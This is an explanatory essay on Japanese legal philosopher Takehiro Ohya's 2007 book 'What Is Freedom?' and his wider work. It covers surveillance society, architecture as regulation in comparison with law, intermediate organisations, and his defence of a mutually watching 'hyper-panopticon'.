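# Takehiro Ohya's "What Is Freedom?" (2007) on surveillance, architecture and the individual

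## The book, its author and the Japanese debate on surveillance

*Jiyū to wa nanika* (自由とは何か, "What Is Freedom?") is a book on law, technology and personal freedom by the Japanese legal philosopher Takehiro Ohya. Chikuma Shobō published it in 2007 in Chikuma Shinsho, a series of small paperbacks for general readers. Its subtitle translates as "Surveillance Society and the Disappearance of the 'Individual'". In a surveillance society, collecting information about people is a routine means of governing and doing business. The individual (*kojin*) is the autonomous, responsible person who signs contracts, votes and stands trial, and whom modern law takes as its basic unit.

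Ohya asks what happens to freedom when governments, companies and neighbours steer people by watching them and designing their surroundings, as well as by law. According to the sociologist Yohei Nojiri (2011), whose *監視社会における近代的個人をめぐる構図* compares rival theories of the person under surveillance, Ohya holds that a surveillance society diminishes people's standing as subjects who act, and with it the freedom that depends on that standing. In Nojiri's account, liberals therefore have to rebuild a "logic of the subject" that modern liberalism took for granted.

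### From legal interpretation to computer networks

Ohya studied public law at the University of Tokyo from 1993 to 1997, where he met his future supervisor, the legal philosopher Tatsuo Inoue. He first used the philosophy of language to study whether a legal text has one correct interpretation, a question that had little to do with surveillance. Keio University's *Jurisprudence*, a profile from November 2019, describes his position as "radical conventionalism", the view that earlier agreement about the words of a rule does not fix the outcome of a new case. On this view, people create the outcome by agreeing at the moment of interpretation. His work on rules and their meaning won him a prize from the Japan Association of Legal Philosophy in 2005, according to his staff record, Keio University's *Ohya, Takehiro*.

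Ohya took up his second subject, the effects of the internet on society, partly because of career advice. Inoue told him to find something more concrete, which would help him get a post and be easier to explain to the public. Ohya has called this reason "external". In the 2019 profile he added that he may have sensed all along that the two fields were related, since the internet, like law, is an artificial structure that takes shape through other people's actions.

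*情報化・言論・自由* ("Informatisation, Speech, Freedom"), a long student paper from Ohya's last undergraduate year, 1996–97, shows how early this interest began. In it he set out to revise his teacher's idea of "justice as conversation", which holds that people with no common purpose can still live together by keeping to the manners of good conversation. Ohya thought the idea too broad, because it put a greeting in the street in the same class as an argument about ethics. He narrowed it to discussion, which he defined as an exchange on a definite point in which the parties try to clarify where they agree and differ. On this account, speech is free when the parties keep violence, bribes and other irrelevant pressure out of the discussion and people have a real chance of joining it.

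He then compared media by these conditions. A meeting in person favours whoever can travel to the room and speak fast, and it lets old quarrels and interests affect the argument. Electronic mail and bulletin boards allow a Japanese speaker to take her time over an English text, and Ohya wrote that the properties of the system secure this equality to some degree. He also warned that some people would fail to adapt to the new machines, and that the popular remedies, graphical screens and single-purpose devices, would have unintended results, which he illustrated with the case of disabled users. His overall verdict was still favourable. A decade before the book, Ohya already treated the design of a medium as widening or narrowing people's freedom, though he focused mainly on how it could widen it.

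After four years as a research fellow in Tokyo, Ohya moved to Nagoya University as an associate professor in 2001 and became a full professor there in 2013. He has taught at Keio University in Tokyo since October 2015. In 2007, the year the book was published, he began leading a three-year research grant on the "formation of autonomous subject" and the changing structure of government in the information society. He returned to the theme for general readers in *自由か、さもなくば幸福か?* ("Liberty, or Else Happiness?"; Ohya, 2014), which describes possible societies of the twenty-first century.

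### What Japanese critics were arguing about

Surveillance was already much debated in Japan when Ohya's book appeared. In *21世紀の監視社会論*, a survey of this century's writing on surveillance, the sociologist Akeo Tabata (2026) tracks the phrase *kanshi shakai* ("surveillance society") in the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun*. It first appeared in an article in 1987 and spread in the second half of the 1990s. The newspaper used it in 46 articles in 2003 and in more than twenty in each year from 2004 to 2007. Critics had used an older phrase, *kanri shakai* ("managed society"), since the 1960s to complain that large organisations were crushing the individual, so Japanese readers had terms for the loss of freedom to big systems well before most of them had an internet connection.

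The dispute concerned Juki-net, a network that links the resident registers kept by Japan's municipalities so that offices across the country can share each resident's name, address, sex and date of birth. Opposition grew from 1998, when the bill went before parliament. Opponents called the network unconstitutional and sued the state in 35 places. The government launched the first stage in August 2002 and the full system a year later, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2008. By Tabata's figures, only about 5 per cent of the population ever took the identity card that came with it.

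Street cameras were the other main grievance. Toshimaru Ogura, then a professor at Toyama University, edited a 2001 collection that covered cameras, wiretapping, police number-plate readers, biometrics and Juki-net, and a 2003 volume devoted to opposing security cameras. Local councils were passing "community safety" ordinances in the same years, influenced by the New York doctrine that tolerating small disorders invites serious crime. The media lawyer Yasuhiko Tajima organised a group to reject the surveillance society, and he and the journalist Takao Saito produced several books against it. Few people defended surveillance, but Tabata singles out Takehiko Aoyagi, whose 2006 book on "cyber surveillance society" argued that Japan protected privacy too much and should welcome such a society.

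Tabata observes that the great majority of Japanese writers on surveillance have criticised public authorities, while those in Europe and North America often criticise private technology companies. The Japanese focus made sense for lawyers trained on constitutional rights, who look first for violations by the government. Ohya thought it too narrow. In a 2004 article he wrote that the desire to watch is not a monopoly of the state, a remark that Nojiri takes as the starting point of his whole approach. Companies, neighbourhood associations and private individuals had all begun to use the same equipment, and winning every Juki-net lawsuit would not have removed the shopkeeper's camera. The older criticism was still valid, and Nojiri himself says that it remained so after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when governments brought iris scanners into airports.

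Other writers in philosophy and criticism asked how the new kind of control works on people, whoever runs it. The standard picture was the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which inmates never know when a guard is watching and so learn to police themselves. Control of this kind depends on the inmate's mind. The French historian and philosopher Michel Foucault had made the Panopticon an emblem of modern power in 1975. In 1990 Gilles Deleuze, another French philosopher, argued that closed institutions such as the prison were losing their power and giving way to a looser, never-ending management that tracks each person through constantly changing numbers, as performance pay does.

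The critic Hiroki Azuma built on Deleuze in "Jōhō jiyūron" ("On Freedom and Information"), a series in the monthly *Chūō Kōron* in 2002 and 2003. He proposed the term "environment-management power" (*kankyō kanri-gata kenryoku*) for control that guides people by shaping their surroundings rather than their beliefs. It works through what the American lawyer Lawrence Lessig calls architecture, meaning a physical or digital built environment that makes some actions possible and others difficult or impossible. Nojiri illustrates the difference between guiding people by rules and by architecture with an example from the legal philosopher Kaoru Ando. Drivers stop at a red light because they have internalized a rule and obey it. If engineers build cars that stop by themselves at red lights, drivers no longer need the rule or have to decide anything.

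Not everyone concluded that such techniques dissolve the self. In a 2003 book, Sonoe Omoda, a historian of social thought, studied criminal profiling and digital mapping and found that both treat people as patterns of behaviour and disregard their personalities. But she denied that people would come to see themselves as bundles of data. She worried instead that the way people are managed would grow more distant from how they experience their own lives, leaving fewer points at which they could notice the conflict and resist. Ohya's subtitle makes a stronger claim than hers, which is a reason to ask exactly what he thinks disappears.

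### Two kinds of liberty and an article of 2004

Ohya approached these questions through a distinction that the Oxford philosopher Isaiah Berlin drew in a 1958 lecture. Negative liberty is the absence of interference by other people. Positive liberty is self-mastery, which means that a person's own reason directs what she does. A smoker who has resolved to quit and is standing outside a tobacconist's has negative liberty if nobody bars the door or pushes her through it. If she goes in anyway because of a craving she wishes she did not have, she falls short of positive liberty.

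Positive liberty is close to autonomy, or self-determination, which in this debate means the capacity to foresee the results of one's acts, to choose among them and to answer for the choice. In 2004, Ohya similarly described the subject as a being who is aware of the consequences of her acts and whom others can therefore hold responsible.

The 2004 article, "Jōhōka shakai ni okeru jiyū no unmei" ("The Fate of Freedom in the Information Society"), appeared in the journal *Shisō*. According to Nojiri, Ohya starts there from Berlin's distinction and Inoue's criticism of it, and finds a gap in negative liberty. Under Berlin's definition, natural obstacles such as mountains do not make anyone unfree, and neither do plain impossibilities or hindrances that nobody intended. Ohya argues that people experience architecture as this kind of obstacle. If planners have kept tobacconists out of the smoker's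 district altogether, no one turns her away from a shop, and she sees the lack of one as simply a fact about the neighbourhood.

A defender of Berlin could reply that the planners did interfere, since they meant to stop her smoking. This reply works if somebody had such an intention and she can find out about it. It is much weaker for surroundings that resulted from many small commercial and technical decisions, and it does not help a person who never suspects that anyone made a decision. The British philosopher John Gray, whom Nojiri cites in a note, had pointed out the same weakness with a different argument. If we measure people's freedom by their desires, there is no lack of freedom in a "brave new world" designed so that desires and opportunities always match.

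The article then describes what Ohya calls the "kind society", which removes dangers by gently removing the actions that could lead to them. He names its principle the "logic of care" (*hairyo no ronri*) and contrasts it with the logic of the subject. He argues that the logic of care reduces a person to a collection of attributes to be handled, and that talk of free self-determination then becomes empty because it no longer describes anyone. Ohya accepts that every society narrows people's choices, but he objects to hiding the options beforehand, because people then cannot see the limit and have no occasion to criticise it. In his account, the fate of freedom in the information society depends on which logic people adopt, and he asks liberals to restore the logic of the subject.

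Nojiri cites the article and the book together for the same thesis, so the central claim was in place three years before the book appeared in 2007. He takes the details above, including the kind society and the two logics, from the article, with page references to it. The two works share a conclusion, but that alone does not show that the book is an expanded version of the article.

### Reception

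Nojiri's paper is also part of the book's reception. It presents Ohya as the spokesman for one of three positions on the modern individual, labelled "the liberal subject". Ando, who published *Tōchi to kōri* ("Government and Utility") in 2007 as well, holds an opposing position. He is a utilitarian who judges ways of governing by the total satisfaction they produce. In his view, each moment of consciousness matters morally, and the person who links those moments is only a means to the total. Governments have relied on autonomous individuals because people who restrain themselves are easy to govern. Ando concludes that the modern individual is no longer needed once architecture can do the job more efficiently, and that whether the result looks like a dystopia depends largely on what people are used to. The two legal philosophers agree that such techniques can work without autonomous individuals,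 but disagree about whether that is a problem.

The third position belongs to David Lyon, the Canadian sociologist whose *Surveillance Society*, translated into Japanese in 2002, made the subject widely known in Japan. Lyon thinks that watching can be both control and care, as when a parent watches a child, and he draws on Christian thought to describe people bound to one another by trust. Nojiri prefers this approach because Lyon starts from relations between people, whereas Ohya and Ando are both stuck on how much the individual is worth. Nojiri admits that the approach needs a basis outside a community of shared faith. A theory of relations also doesn't settle who is responsible for an act, which a lawyer has to ask. Nojiri uses *hairyo*, "care", both for what Lyon wants more of and for what Ohya fears, but the two differ. Lyon means one person's attention to another, while the care Ohya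 fears, that of the kind society, makes such attention unnecessary.

The book's influence is harder to see outside legal philosophy. Tabata's survey covers several dozen Japanese and foreign works, discusses Azuma's idea and lists Ando's book in its bibliography, but it doesn't mention Ohya, even in the bibliography. Tabata did leave the disputed questions to a later paper, where Ohya would fit better than in a catalogue of exposés. Ohya's standing on the topic is clearer among legal philosophers. He wrote the 2023 entry on "Surveillance Society" in the *Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy*.

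## Architecture and law: control before and after the act

Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, lists four things that regulate behaviour: law, social norms, the market and architecture. Legislators tell people how to behave and threaten to punish those who disobey. Communities enforce norms more loosely, by criticising or avoiding those who break them. Sellers limit access to goods by charging for them. Architecture regulates people through their surroundings. A wall makes it hard to spy on the neighbours, and a highway between two districts keeps their residents apart. On the internet, software and hardware constrain people in the same way.

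### Four ways to clear an underpass

Ohya's December 2018 talk *自律・代理・信頼* ("Autonomy, Agency, Trust") explains the four methods through a single problem. Suppose a city wants to stop homeless people from sleeping in an underpass. It can make sleeping there a crime and punish those who do it. Local people can try to talk the sleepers out of it and shun those who refuse, which Ohya likens to *murahachibu*, the old village custom of cutting a household off from the community. The market can also be used. Hardly anyone prefers a concrete floor to a soft bed indoors, but homeless people cannot afford the bed, so a free shelter or a subsidy for cheap rooms would draw them away without any order. The remaining method is to change the floor. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government did this in the underpass between the west exit of Shinjuku station and its offices, by putting what it called artistic objects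 in the recesses along the wall where homeless people often slept.

Ohya doesn't rank these methods in the talk, but they affect the sleeper differently. Under the ban she can still lie down and risk arrest. The subsidy gives her a new choice, while the objects stop her from lying down there. A government can also combine the methods, as Lessig shows with smoking. It can ban smoking, tax cigarettes, pay for advertisements against them, or order manufacturers to cut the nicotine. All of these are acts of government, but the tax works through the market, the advertisements through norms, and the nicotine rule through the cigarette itself. In Shinjuku, too, a public authority was responsible for the objects, as it would have been for a ban.

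Ohya's other example comes from his years at Nagoya University, when he often flew abroad for work. He inspected the sofas in the international departure lobby of Nagoya's airport and found no three seats in a row without an armrest. The armrests divide a sofa for five into two, two and one, and a sofa for three into two and one. Travellers cannot stretch out on their backs, so the airport needs no rule against lying down and no guard to wake people up. At Incheon airport, near Seoul, three seats run together, and Ohya has slept there with his bag for a pillow, as many backpackers do.

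### How a penalty works before the act

Ohya explains what is special about law by starting from what would happen without it. Anyone harmed by another person's act would simply have to bear the loss. Courts and legislators regulate after the act by moving that loss. They make a careless actor pay damages, order compensation in some cases even where nobody was at fault, or spread the cost through insurance.

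Most people, however, think ahead. A builder who knows she will have to pay for cracks in the house next door digs more carefully, or digs somewhere else. In Ohya's account, lawmakers define an act and attach a sanction to it, people foresee the sanction, and they avoid the act or take precautions. Fewer events then meet the definition, so regulation after the act turns into regulation before it. In *Society 5.0 と人格なき統治* ("Society 5.0 and Government without Persons"), Ohya (2021) points out that lawmakers threaten punishment in the hope that the occasions for using it will disappear.

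The slide that presents this mechanism cites "Lessig (1999)" and "Ohya (2007)". The slides have no bibliography, but *Jiyū to wa nanika* appeared in 2007, so the second citation is good evidence that the mechanism was already in the book. The underpass and airport seat examples have no such citation and may be later illustrations.

Lessig's own version differs slightly. In an appendix to *Code 2.0*, the second edition of his 1999 book, Lessig (2006) asks what keeps a person out of the house of a neighbour who is away for the weekend. A lock blocks her as she tries to enter. To an outside observer, the law of trespass and the neighbours' disapproval affect her only after she has broken in, but from her own point of view they may stop her much earlier, when she first thinks of breaking in. Lessig says that he pays his taxes honestly because he has made the rule his own, not because of the threat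 of jail. Ohya's typical citizen, by contrast, anticipates the sanction and acts to avoid it.

The difference affects how fragile law is. If people obey mostly from habit, they may keep obeying for some time after they can no longer foresee the consequences of their actions, which would make Ohya's loop less fragile than it looks. But people first have to acquire the habit. Lessig compares them to a child who keeps her hand away from a flame because she once burned it, and he stresses that making a rule one's own takes work.

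Ohya says that the loop runs only if people can tell what the rule covers and are able to comply with it. A law that ordered people to choose death would fail. His slide refers to the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who in *The Morality of Law* (1964) counted clarity and the possibility of compliance among the requirements that rules must meet to work as law. People also need the autonomy to foresee the sanction and avoid it. Ohya thinks modern life strains these conditions, because society has grown so complex that people find it increasingly hard to predict the consequences of their actions.

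His example shows how easily the conditions fail, though he doesn't use it for this purpose. A woman with no home and no money may understand a ban on sleeping in the underpass, but if she has nowhere else to sleep, she cannot comply, and the police can arrest her every week without deterring her. The cheap room would make the ban workable by giving her a way to obey. The objects on the floor stop her from sleeping there whether or not she has anywhere else to go.

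### What architecture can do without

Architecture can control people who don't foresee its effects. A lock, as Lessig observes, stops a thief who doesn't know it is there, whereas a law that secretly punished people for offences they had never heard of would not change their behaviour. Satoshi Narihara, a scholar of information law, developed such remarks into a systematic comparison in *The Relationships between Law and Architecture in the Information Society* (2011), which draws three contrasts. Law typically responds after a breach, depends on people anticipating the penalty, and requires officials to apply it. Architecture typically prevents the act, works on people who are unaware of it, and needs nobody to enforce it.

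Narihara cites Ohya along with Lessig for two of these contrasts. He cites Ohya's 2008 article on surveillance and freedom, from a police-studies journal, for the timing, and the 2004 *Shisō* article for the point about awareness. He does not cite the 2007 book.

Narihara relies partly on Yo Matsuo, a legal philosopher now at Nagoya University, for the point that architecture enforces itself. Matsuo (2008), in *Natures of regulatory functions in architecture and its significance*, defines architecture as the "controllable physical environment". He argues that people cannot ignore it, that it works whether or not they recognise it as regulation, and that it needs no one to carry it out. This makes it efficient, but it also removes occasions to reconsider whether a rule is right. For example, a police officer may decide to leave an old man asleep in an underpass in January, but a steel fixture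 that prevents sleeping there allows no exceptions. Matsuo's abstract discusses Lessig and does not mention Ohya.

Lessig gives a grimmer example of the same loss. He writes that the United States Army found in tests that its missile silo crews did not reliably launch when ordered to. Wiring every missile to one button on the president's desk would solve this problem, but it would also remove any chance that a soldier might refuse a terrible order.

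By 2021 Ohya was making a similar argument, without citing Matsuo. He pointed out that nobody expects the police to enforce Japan's Minor Offences Act to the letter, and that legal systems depend on people showing leniency and sometimes disobeying. In Greek myth, the king of Troy orders a servant to kill the infant Paris, but the servant leaves him on a mountain, where a shepherd finds him. Ohya asks what the servant could do if machines carried out each order as soon as someone gave it.

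The claim that architecture goes unnoticed is weaker, and Ohya's own examples count against it. He says the message of the Shinjuku objects is now plain, and he understood the armrests at once because he wanted to lie down. People often notice architecture when it gets in their way. More importantly, it works even if they don't, and they can see an object without recognising its purpose. Calling the objects art helps to hide what they are for.

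In *Professor Yoh Matsuo looks beyond legal texts*, an interview by Ayatsuka (2026), Matsuo describes his favourite example, a staircase in a Stockholm station that plays notes like a piano. After it was installed, 66 per cent more people took the stairs instead of the escalator beside them. The staircase is easy to see, but a commuter might not guess that its builders wanted her to exercise more. She can still take the escalator, so the word "architecture" now covers lures as well as barriers.

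### Where the contrast blurs

Waori Sasahara had already complained about this breadth in *From Lessig to Pound* (2009). She says that Japanese scholars often cite Lessig's concept although its meaning outside cyberspace is obscure, and that this ambiguity seems to have led to misunderstanding. She argues that architecture is code in cyberspace and, today, information or data in physical space. She compares Lessig's four regulators with the "agencies" of social control in the work of the American jurist Roscoe Pound, and argues that Lessig's scheme lacks the ideal element in Pound's, from which lawyers can learn what the agencies are for. Lawyers need this element more, she argues, as the agencies become more effective.

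Her abstract, like Matsuo's, does not mention Ohya, and his 2018 talk does not reply to her, but the talk's examples fit her definition poorly, since an armrest is neither information nor data. Her complaint about ambiguity is harder to dismiss. Lessig counts both the speed of light and a locked door as architecture, because both constrain people without anyone having to act. Ohya has to distinguish the two for his argument about freedom. In his 2004 article he worried that people mistake man-made limits for natural ones, and a category that includes both will not help them see the difference. Matsuo's word "controllable" solves much of this problem by excluding physical limits that nobody could have set differently.

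The contrast between architecture and law is not always clear, even among things people have built. Ohya did not test it on difficult cases in the talk. Lessig discusses the lock and Narihara the content filter. A speed bump is another useful example because it resembles a fine.

A person can defy all three, though not in the way she would defy a law. Breaking a law takes only willingness, while getting past a lock also takes a tool or some skill, and a person who succeeds still faces the law of trespass. A reader who knows how can evade a filter, and Narihara notes that the makers of such controls are in a continuing contest with the people who get round them. The speed bump hardly prevents anything, since a driver can take it at full speed and accept the jolt and the damage to her car. It slows her down only if she sees it coming and expects the jolt, so it depends on foresight, as the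 law does.

Narihara describes a digital counterpart, a virus that spreads through file-sharing networks and exposes the private contents of the computers it infects. It harms people after they have opened a file, and it deters only those who fear it. He adds that whether control comes before or after the act can depend on whose act one has in mind. A website filter, for example, acts before the reader sees a page but after the writer has posted it.

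Law can also work before the act. In a 2009 essay, the utilitarian Kaoru Ando attacked the pairing of law with "after" and architecture with "before". Japanese police, for example, have statutory power to stop certain crimes that are about to happen. Narihara replies that liberal legal systems have kept such powers narrow and that they are hard to use in practice, so it is still reasonable to treat prevention as typical of architecture. This reply supports the pairing as a generalisation but no longer as a definition.

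Ohya can make the concession without undermining his argument if he sorts cases by whether the control depends on a person's own foresight and choice. The speed bump and the fine both do, while the armrest and the officer who grabs someone's arm work regardless of what the person foresees or chooses.

The filter is the hardest of the three to notice. A burglar usually knows when a lock has stopped him, and road engineers paint speed bumps because a bump that drivers don't see breaks axles without slowing anyone down. Filtered search results, however, look complete. In 2018 Ohya imagined a news app that learns he is interested in Keio University and fills his small screen with stories about it, until its rival, Waseda, disappears from his view. Tien argues more generally in *Architectural Regulation and the Evolution of Social Norms* that law normally enters into people's reasoning about what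 to do, whereas architecture shapes the conditions under which they act, and they may not notice it.

### Taking architecture to court

A defendant charged with sleeping in the underpass gets a hearing, where she can argue that the ban is unconstitutional. If an object blocks the spot where she used to sleep, she faces no charge, so to get a judge to review it she has to find out who put it there and why, then bring a case herself.

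According to Narihara, whether she can bring a constitutional challenge depends on how far the state determined the design. He starts from the mainstream view that constitutional rights protect people against the state. An American scholar, Paul Berman, had proposed that courts should review private companies' designs too, but Narihara thinks few constitutional lawyers would accept this. He concludes that judges can apply the constitution where a public body installs the architecture or a statute obliges a private firm to install it. Where the state merely permits or protects a private design, judges have to weigh case by case how deeply the state was involved.

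By this standard the Shinjuku objects and a speed bump on a public road are open to constitutional review, while a householder's lock is not. A filter is also outside review if a company decides by itself to block certain pages, and its customers can complain or leave. But if parliament orders every provider to block them, the state is restricting speech, and Narihara warns that the effect may be as severe as censorship before publication. Lawmakers also think in standards that call for judgement, while programmers mostly have to write fixed rules, so a filter may block material that the statute never covered. Narihara also warns that a government working through a provider's software can blur its own responsibility, so that voters cannot tell that a blocked page results from a policy they could change.

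Lessig makes the same point with an example in which everyone knew who had made the rule. For a time the American government required new cars to have seat belts that fastened automatically. Many drivers hated them and some disabled them. The government could have punished those who did, but chose not to because the political damage would have been too great. Lessig concludes that when software regulates people, what it does should be at least as easy to see as what a law does.

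Narihara (2016) took the subject further in a book on free expression that covers obscenity, copyright, national security and the right to be forgotten. In the preface, he credits Lessig with the concept of architecture and doesn't mention Ohya. He writes there that earlier Japanese writers often stressed that architecture makes law less important and that companies such as Google may come to hold more power than the state. He finds the relation more complicated, because states and companies can restrain each other or cooperate, though not always well.

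## Surveillance: who watches, and who watches the watcher

In *The Formulation of Autonomous Subject and the Transformation of Governance Structure*, the final report on his 2007–2009 research grant, Ohya (2009) describes surveillance as a conflict between the state, the person and intermediate organisations. He rejects the common picture of surveillance as a single scale, which he calls the "one-dimensional model". On that scale, citizens are free when the state knows nothing about them, and every new camera or register makes them less free.

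### The bodies between state and person

Intermediate organisations stand between the state and the person and have power over what people can do. Keio University's profile of Ohya gives churches as the traditional example and multinational corporations as the modern one. They need no special authority, because rights that anyone can hold, such as ownership, let them design the places and services people use.

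Private bodies also watch people more than they used to. In *監視社会化とプライバシー* ("The Spread of Surveillance and Privacy"), Toshio Sakamoto (2020) notes that by some accounts they now hold more personal data than governments do. In Japan, shopkeepers and residents often worked with the police or the local council to put up street cameras. Hiroki Azuma wrote in 2002 of countless "Little Brothers" in place of Orwell's Big Brother, and noticed that some specialists wanted the government to take a larger role. This makes no sense on the one-dimensional view, which treats the government as the enemy of liberty.

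European data protection law shows how the state can help. Suppose a woman wants to leave the company that has handled her email for ten years. Since May 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has given her a right to take her data with her. Officials need power over the company and some knowledge of what it holds to enforce this right, yet she ends up freer, because the company can no longer keep her as a customer by withholding her emails. In his December 2018 talk, Ohya points out that the gain is modest. She can recover the addresses, subject lines and text of her messages, but she has no guaranteed right to the labels that Gmail has added, and no other company has to accept her data.

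In an American example, the state leaves people exposed to private companies. Police photograph everyone they arrest, and local authorities publish the pictures with names, even if the charge is minor or the person turns out to be innocent. Ichiro Ozaki's *相互監視と分散的制裁* ("Mutual Surveillance and Distributed Sanctions", 2022) describes research by Sarah Lageson on companies that collect these photographs, post them online and charge heavily to remove them. A man once arrested over a traffic offence can lose a job because an employer looks him up, although the law forbids such searches. If he pays one company to remove his picture, another can post it. The authorities release the pictures under a rule of openness meant to let citizens check on officials, but the companies use them to gain power over the people photographed.

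Ohya's three-sided picture explains both cases better than the scale does, but it does not allow a quick verdict. A critic using it has to ask who gains power over whom, and a government can always present new powers as protection against companies.

### Discipline, prediction and care

Ohya doesn't think that being watched is simply bad for the individual. In the 2018 talk, he says Bentham meant the Panopticon to produce self-determining people, who restrain themselves because they foresee a sanction, as law also expects them to. On this account, some surveillance helps to form the kind of individual whose disappearance is mentioned in the subtitle of Ohya's 2007 book.

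In his 2021 article, Ohya describes profiling as an attempt to predict what people will want or do from correlations between their attributes. He worries that this overlooks the individual, who may decide otherwise. A prisoner in the Panopticon can avoid punishment by behaving well, but good behaviour does not protect a traveller whom airport staff pull aside because of her name or religion. David Lyon calls such selection "social sorting", and Sakamoto cites his observation that Arabs and Muslims undergo supposedly random airport checks far more often than other people.

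Sakamoto also reports the sociologist Kensuke Suzuki's objection that Lyon is criticising inequality rather than surveillance. If staff checked every passenger in the same way, Lyon's complaint would lose its force, but Ohya's would still hold because a profile reduces even a favoured customer to a bundle of attributes.

The same knowledge can also benefit the person watched. Ohya, who receives treatment for high blood pressure, imagines a vending machine that is linked to his medical records and will not sell him salty soup. He loses that choice but may live longer and so have more choices later. His teacher Inoue had objected to such care because he thought no government was wise enough to give it. Ohya thinks it reckless to rely on this objection when automated systems can collect and analyse far more information than any official could. A critic therefore needs an argument that holds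 even when the watcher is well informed and well meaning. Ohya had taken one such argument from Bentham in 2018.

### The public opinion tribunal

Bentham saw that a guard might abuse his position. His remedy was the "public opinion tribunal", meaning the public acting as judge of those who govern. Ohya explains that citizens must be able to watch their rulers and replace them if necessary, because the state is the only provider of its services in its territory and dissatisfied people cannot switch to another. Tyler's *Jeremy Bentham on open government and privacy* quotes Bentham's hope that tyranny would vanish "could it but once be sufficiently known". Ohya is right to require the power to replace rulers as well, since people may know all about a tyrant and still be unable to remove him.

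Scholars disagree about whether the Panopticon belongs with this democratic side of Bentham. In *Il Demopticon di Jeremy Bentham*, Marchesin (2025) argues that writers on surveillance, following Foucault, have wrongly separated the prison from Bentham's support for representative democracy. In *Contra Bentham*, Duff defends Foucault and treats the Panopticon as a warning. Ohya is closer to Marchesin, but his argument doesn't depend on settling this historical dispute, because someone has to watch the guard whether or not Bentham's prison was a good idea.

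Elections are Ohya's main example of how the public can watch the watchers. When European politicians abolished the death penalty, polls showed that most people opposed abolition. The politicians were betting that voters would come to approve, and voters could remove them if they were wrong. Large technology companies make similar bets about what their users want, but they answer to shareholders. Competition might make these companies accountable to users if users could easily leave, though Ohya's slides note that a few companies dominate the market.

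Ohya then applies the test to China. The credit-scoring services he described in 2018 turn a person's contracts, education and property into a numerical score. A high score can spare someone a hotel deposit or make a visa application easier, and the services suggest ways to raise it. People therefore repay what they borrow and pay their bills promptly, as if a digital god were watching, a phrase Ohya credits to the Chinese themselves. He asks what could be wrong with a society that rewards good conduct.

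Ohya's answer borrows the term "digital Leninism" from the German political scientist Sebastian Heilmann. Travellers in China already needed government ID to buy a plane or long-distance train ticket. According to Ohya, the plan was to use the same identity to connect the scores to a single social credit system, which would also help the authorities find people they considered dangerous. Anyone who misused the system could easily shut people out of society, and China has no free multi-party elections in which voters could remove those in charge or correct their claims about what people want.

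Ohya added that he was not judging how China's rulers actually govern. His argument is about a type of system, so it doesn't depend on how the scoring plans turned out, but we also can't learn much from it about life under those plans.

By 2021 Ohya was describing a problem that elections would not solve. In a Chinese system he discusses, cameras spot pedestrians who cross on a red light, software matches their faces to police records, and street screens show their names and pictures. The fine is reportedly a few hundred yen, and it can be that small because hardly anyone escapes. If police caught only one offender in a hundred, the fine would have to be about 30,000 yen to deter a calculating pedestrian as much as a 300-yen fine that was certain. Ohya expects that governments will also feel free to offer weaker procedural safeguards when penalties are light. He wonders what happens to someone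 who has crossed safely and turns back to help an old man who has fallen. Her face could appear on the screen even if an elected parliament had approved the whole system.

In an interview with the *Yomiuri Shimbun* in about 2020, Ohya judged Chinese-style monitoring unlikely in Japan. But in a note to his 2021 article, he says that Chinese governance is not fundamentally alien to Japan's, or perhaps to the West's, because it too tries to carry out the law efficiently for people's benefit. He thinks it lacks any hesitation about overriding human habits such as lying and disobedience. Japan's protection from such monitoring would then depend partly on keeping that hesitation. Public attitudes can shift quickly, as they did over street cameras, which many Japanese had opposed until the late 1990s.

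### Three possible societies

In his 2014 book, *Liberty, or Else Happiness?*, Ohya asks where the conflict between state, person and intermediate organisations might lead. The Keio profile lists three models. In a "new Middle Ages", powerful private bodies rule alongside the state, as churches once did. Under "government house utilitarianism", a benevolent elite arranges everyone else's happiness. The British philosopher Bernard Williams coined that term with a colonial governor's residence in mind. In a "hyper-panopticon", everyone watches everyone else, and people watch the state as closely as it watches them.

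Ohya finds only the hyper-panopticon acceptable, though he admits that it is unpleasant. He would choose it only if people had to abandon the basic principles of modern society and pick one of the three. He prefers it because he thinks it alone satisfies justice, which he understands as universal equality. In a new Middle Ages, what a person may do depends on which lord she serves. A benevolent elite is not subject to the arrangements it makes for others. In the hyper-panopticon nobody has such a privileged position, so the public opinion tribunal covers everyone.

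Other writers had imagined something similar. Tabata mentions the science fiction writer David Brin, whose *The Transparent Society* (1998) describes a world that exposes the powerful and the powerless alike, and Jeffrey Rosen, who in 2004 used the word "omnipticon" for a society in which all watch all. Ohya is distinctive in defending universal watching on grounds of justice. He does not promise that people will enjoy it, but he considers it the least bad way to treat them equally.

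Shinya Oie's *技術の媒介と人間の自由* ("Technological Mediation and Human Freedom") uses the phrase "the new Middle Ages" for the present, whereas the Keio profile uses it for a possible future. Oie takes up Ohya's comparison with medieval Europe, where a man could in principle serve several lords at once. Companies now arrange technology for their own purposes, and the strongest govern people's conduct about as much as law does. People give up freedom from interference in return for guidance that makes life go better.

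Oie is less gloomy about this than Ohya. He thinks people can still shape their own lives by using what companies offer and coldly dropping it when it no longer suits them. But they need technical literacy and some cunning, and he warns that society may exclude those who have neither. His medieval comparison is also limited, because someone with several lords can play them off against each other only if she can leave one. The woman who would lose her Gmail labels already loses something small by moving.

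### Unequal watchers

Ohya's case for the hyper-panopticon assumes that people with unequal power can watch one another equally. Ozaki's study of online shaming is a useful test of this assumption, although he doesn't discuss Ohya and presents his account as a hypothesis. In November 2021 a woman posted a video of two men who, she said, had assaulted her near Shibuya station in Tokyo. She wrote that the police could do nothing without knowing who the men were. Within hours strangers had published the men's names, employer, addresses and schools. Several went to the employer's premises, and the company accepted the men's resignations the same day.

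Mutual watching helped her when, by her account, the state had not. But the men lost their jobs before any court had heard the case, and the record may follow them for life, because each new search makes the event seem recent again. Ozaki stresses that nobody can escape such punishment by moving away, since the community that imposes it has no borders. Ozaki also cites research by Shinichi Yamaguchi, who found that very few people post the repeated attacks in these campaigns, so although everyone may be able to watch, those with the most time and anger do most of the punishing.

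The gap is wider when a person faces an organisation. A job applicant and a large company might each read everything about the other. The company can reject her because of an old photograph, while she can do little with its records unless a regulator, a court or many other people act with her. Knowing as much as the company gives her equal standing only if she can also impose consequences, which is what Ohya demanded of the public opinion tribunal in 2018.

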